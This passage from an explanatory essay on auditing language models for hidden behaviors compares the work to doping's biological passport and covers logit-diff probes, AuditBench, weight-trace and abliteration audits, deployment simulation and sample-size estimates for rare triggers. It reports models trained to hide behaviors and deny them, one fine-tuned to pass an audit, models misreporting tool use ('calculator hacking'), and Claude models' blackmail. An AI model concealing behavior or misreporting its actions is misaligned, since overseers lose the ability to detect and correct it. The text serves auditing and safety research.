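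Δ(v, x) = new model's logit for v − original model's logit for v

They did this on passages of ordinary text and counted which fragments most often had the largest increases. "Chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of chemical elements were near the top. They found fragments related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, although the model had been trained to hide them. Color words also increased on Spanish and multilingual passages, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

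This is the best evidence that comparing versions of a model can uncover something training has hidden. However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched the words to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to discover what the model does with chocolate. A word such as "math" could fit almost anything. The method also requires the version of the model from before the secret was added.

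*AuditBench* shows that corrective training can make an auditor's job much harder. The researchers gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, used automated red-teaming to find prompts that made the models confess, and trained them not to confess. The models kept the behaviors. An AI investigator then questioned each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Averaged across different sets of tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalized confessions. On these models, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary chat alone.

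In all three studies, training had kept the model from admitting the behavior, but the behavior still appeared in some ordinary answers. For example, auditors could see Haiku put chocolate in sushi. None of the studies tested a behavior that red-teaming had confined to a rare trigger, which would probably be harder to find.

#### Traces in the weights

Auditors can also examine the weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores each training update against reference sets of known updates. When 5% of the training was harmful, a harmful update scored higher than a harmless one in about 99.5% of comparisons. This is encouraging for developers who want to check a supplier's fine-tuning, but corrective training that hides a behavior might leave a different trace.

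A model can also be trained to evade detection. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit for detecting models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. The audit caught 53 of 57 such models, but it missed another that the researchers had fine-tuned specifically to pass. One evasion isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that this marker is easier to separate from the behavior than red cells are from endurance.

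### Sampling real use

Real conversations contain triggers that no tester would think of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write another. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. After a release, OpenAI can take the same measurements on real traffic to check each forecast.

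For harmful content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation also forecast that lying about tools would rise from 65 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 to 198 in GPT-5.4, close to the actual 207. But it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the simulation.

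The simulation largely avoids being recognized as a test. In separate runs, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both its simulated and its real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each traditional set of tests. That should help detect behavior that appears only outside tests, but Williams and colleagues did not try their method on a model with a known hidden flaw. Most of their results also exclude business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, where other triggers might appear.

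#### How many samples are enough?

If each sample has an independent probability p of showing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance,

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure | p | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.41% failure rate when every prompt contains the cue | 0.41% | 730 |
| The same model, when 1% of prompts contain the cue | 0.0041% | 73,000 |
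| A trigger in one input in 10,000 that works 90% of the time | 0.009% | 33,000 |
| A trigger that never occurs in the sampled inputs | 0 | No number is enough |

Dubiński and colleagues measured a failure rate of 0.41% with a coding cue after training GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations. A tester who knew the cue could find a failure in an afternoon, while one who sampled ordinary requests might need 100 times as many answers.

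The samples also have to be different inputs. Running Kaplan's 180 prompts 185 times would give about 33,000 answers, but if none of the prompts contained the trigger, the extra runs would add nothing.

Someone also has to recognize the failure. In 33,000 samples, the trigger in the third row would cause only about three failures. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of good answers would add about 330 false alarms, so reviewers would sort through more than 100 false alarms for each real failure. If the detector caught only half of the failures, the developer would need twice as many samples.

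Large companies can afford samples of this size. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 answers to look for new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. A sample that large would contain about 63 failures from that trigger. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect a new behavior only after ten examples, which gave a detection limit of about 0.003%. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

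Developers may be able to make rare failures more common during testing. *CANARY* (2026) exaggerated the difference between two checkpoints while the model wrote, and harmful behavior appeared five times as often as in normal use. If the same increase held for behavior with a rare trigger, developers would need a fifth as many samples to find it, but the inputs might still need to contain something close to the trigger.

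### What makes a baseline unreliable?

The passport works poorly for an athlete who was already doping at the first test, and developers can't be sure that a model starts without unwanted behavior. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the original model behind a suspect one is often public, so auditors can compare the two to see what fine-tuning changed. But this comparison doesn't show that the original was free of unwanted behavior. The Claude models' blackmail came mainly from a gap in safety training and from patterns in general text, so comparing them with an earlier version might have shown no difference.

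Legitimate changes cause the opposite problem. Individual limits make sense for blood because an athlete's natural average stays fairly stable, but developers want each new model to be different. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran identical prompts on four years of releases and found that whether a model keeps its position under pressure depends on its generation. In OpenAI's data, behavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain some of that variation. Limits wide enough to allow for all this would miss small changes, and narrow ones would flag every release.

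Comparing the model with a matched twin trained without the suspicious data would separate the effect of that data from the effect of training in general. Developers could afford this for a small fine-tuning run, but few could train a frontier model twice.

A baseline also loses its value if developers train on it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists "contamination or Goodharting" among the risks it considers. Goodharting refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A developer who sees drift on a private set of questions may be tempted to train on those questions, but the record would then look normal again even if the behavior remained. It would be safer to treat the drift as a sign of a possible problem and write new training examples without copying the questions.

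### Is the comparison worth keeping?

The main argument for the comparison is that it directs attention to unexplained change. The passport held up better than tests for single substances because officials no longer had to know which drug an athlete had used. A similar approach has worked on models. Kaplan's internal measurements showed a change that was not visible in the answers, and Kocher and colleagues found leads to beliefs they had not specifically searched for. Developers could use an odd change between versions to decide where the red team should look next, as cycling officials used odd blood profiles to choose whom to test.

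The comparison could easily lead developers to trust a model's stable record more than the evidence supports. The biological passport depends on a physiological link that models lack, and even with that link, the software in one trial flagged nobody who took small doses of EPO. Talk of evasion may also lead developers to look for a motive when the cause is a gap in the training data.

The doping comparison is a good guide to where to look for problems in a model. An unexplained change deserves investigation, but a lack of change is a poor reason to stop looking, because it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

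Developers could test the idea with something like the blind EPO trials. They would give some copies of a model a known flaw, let a red team train each copy until it passed, and add control copies that never had the flaw but received the same corrective training. Reviewers would then try to identify which copies had started with the flaw, using only their records.
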